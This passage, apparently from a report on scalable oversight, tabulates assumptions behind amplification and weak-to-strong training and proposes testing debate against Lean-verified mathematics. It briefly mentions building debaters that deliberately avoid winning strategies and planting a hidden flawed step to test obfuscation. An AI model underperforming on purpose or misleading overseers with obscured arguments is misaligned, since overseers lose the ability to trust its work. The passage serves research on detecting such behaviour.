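| Amplification | The model stays trustworthy through every round | Untested | None |
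| Weak-to-strong | A strong model can outperform its flawed labels | Tested | Language, chess and image tasks |
| Weak-to-strong | The model won't copy human mistakes | By proxy | Small models' mistakes and artificial ones |
| Weak-to-strong | Weak labels can bring out knowledge that no person has | Untested | An image model that had never seen human labels |
| Weak-to-strong | Supervisors can tell without an answer key whether training worked | Untested | Methods that researchers selected using an answer key |

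Researchers can make progress on some of the untested rows without superhuman AI. For example, Buhl and colleagues suggest looking for debaters that avoid winning strategies by building models that do this on purpose and checking whether training can overcome it. But researchers can't directly test whether weak labels bring out knowledge that no person has until a model has such knowledge and they can confirm it.

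### Mathematics beyond the experts

Mathematics can now meet both conditions. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI, Claude, had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

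Statements that a model can settle in Lean, but that mathematicians cannot settle alone, would let researchers test oversight across a real gap in ability. One such experiment might run as follows:

1. A model proves or disproves a set of new statements in Lean, and the researchers hide the results.
2. Two debaters argue in ordinary mathematical language about whether each statement is true.
3. A mathematician who has not seen the formal proof gives a verdict and a level of confidence.
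4. The researchers compare the verdict with the hidden result, and with the verdicts of other mathematicians who worked alone or heard from one adviser.

Many statements would be too hard for the judge to settle alone, so the judge would not need an artificial handicap. The researchers could also test obfuscation by altering one step in a long proof and using the formal version to confirm that the altered step fails. To test weak-to-strong training, they could have mathematicians label statements by their best guess, train a model on those labels, and use the checked proofs to see whether the model did better than the mathematicians.

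A computer-checked proof is not evidence that debate works. Lean checks every line by fixed rules, so persuasion, fatigue and distraction can't affect the result, and it doesn't need an opponent to point out mistakes. In the 2018 theory, this is the single-move case, in which one party supplies a proof and a machine checks it. Debate is for questions where the full argument is too long to write out or depends on human judgment. A reliable checker lets people trust a proof even if they don't trust the system that produced it, but they still have to make sure that the formal statement matches what they meant.

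Success in mathematical debates would also be limited evidence about debates on other subjects. It would show that experts can judge disputes beyond their own ability when every term has an exact meaning, but an expert who spots a gap in a proof may still be misled by rhetoric about economic policy. Failure would be hard to generalise too, because one wrong step can invalidate a proof, while many practical conclusions rest on several independent pieces of evidence. *Empirical Progress on Debate* points to a further limit. What people ask for often differs from what they would want after careful thought, and no formal checker can determine what they would want.
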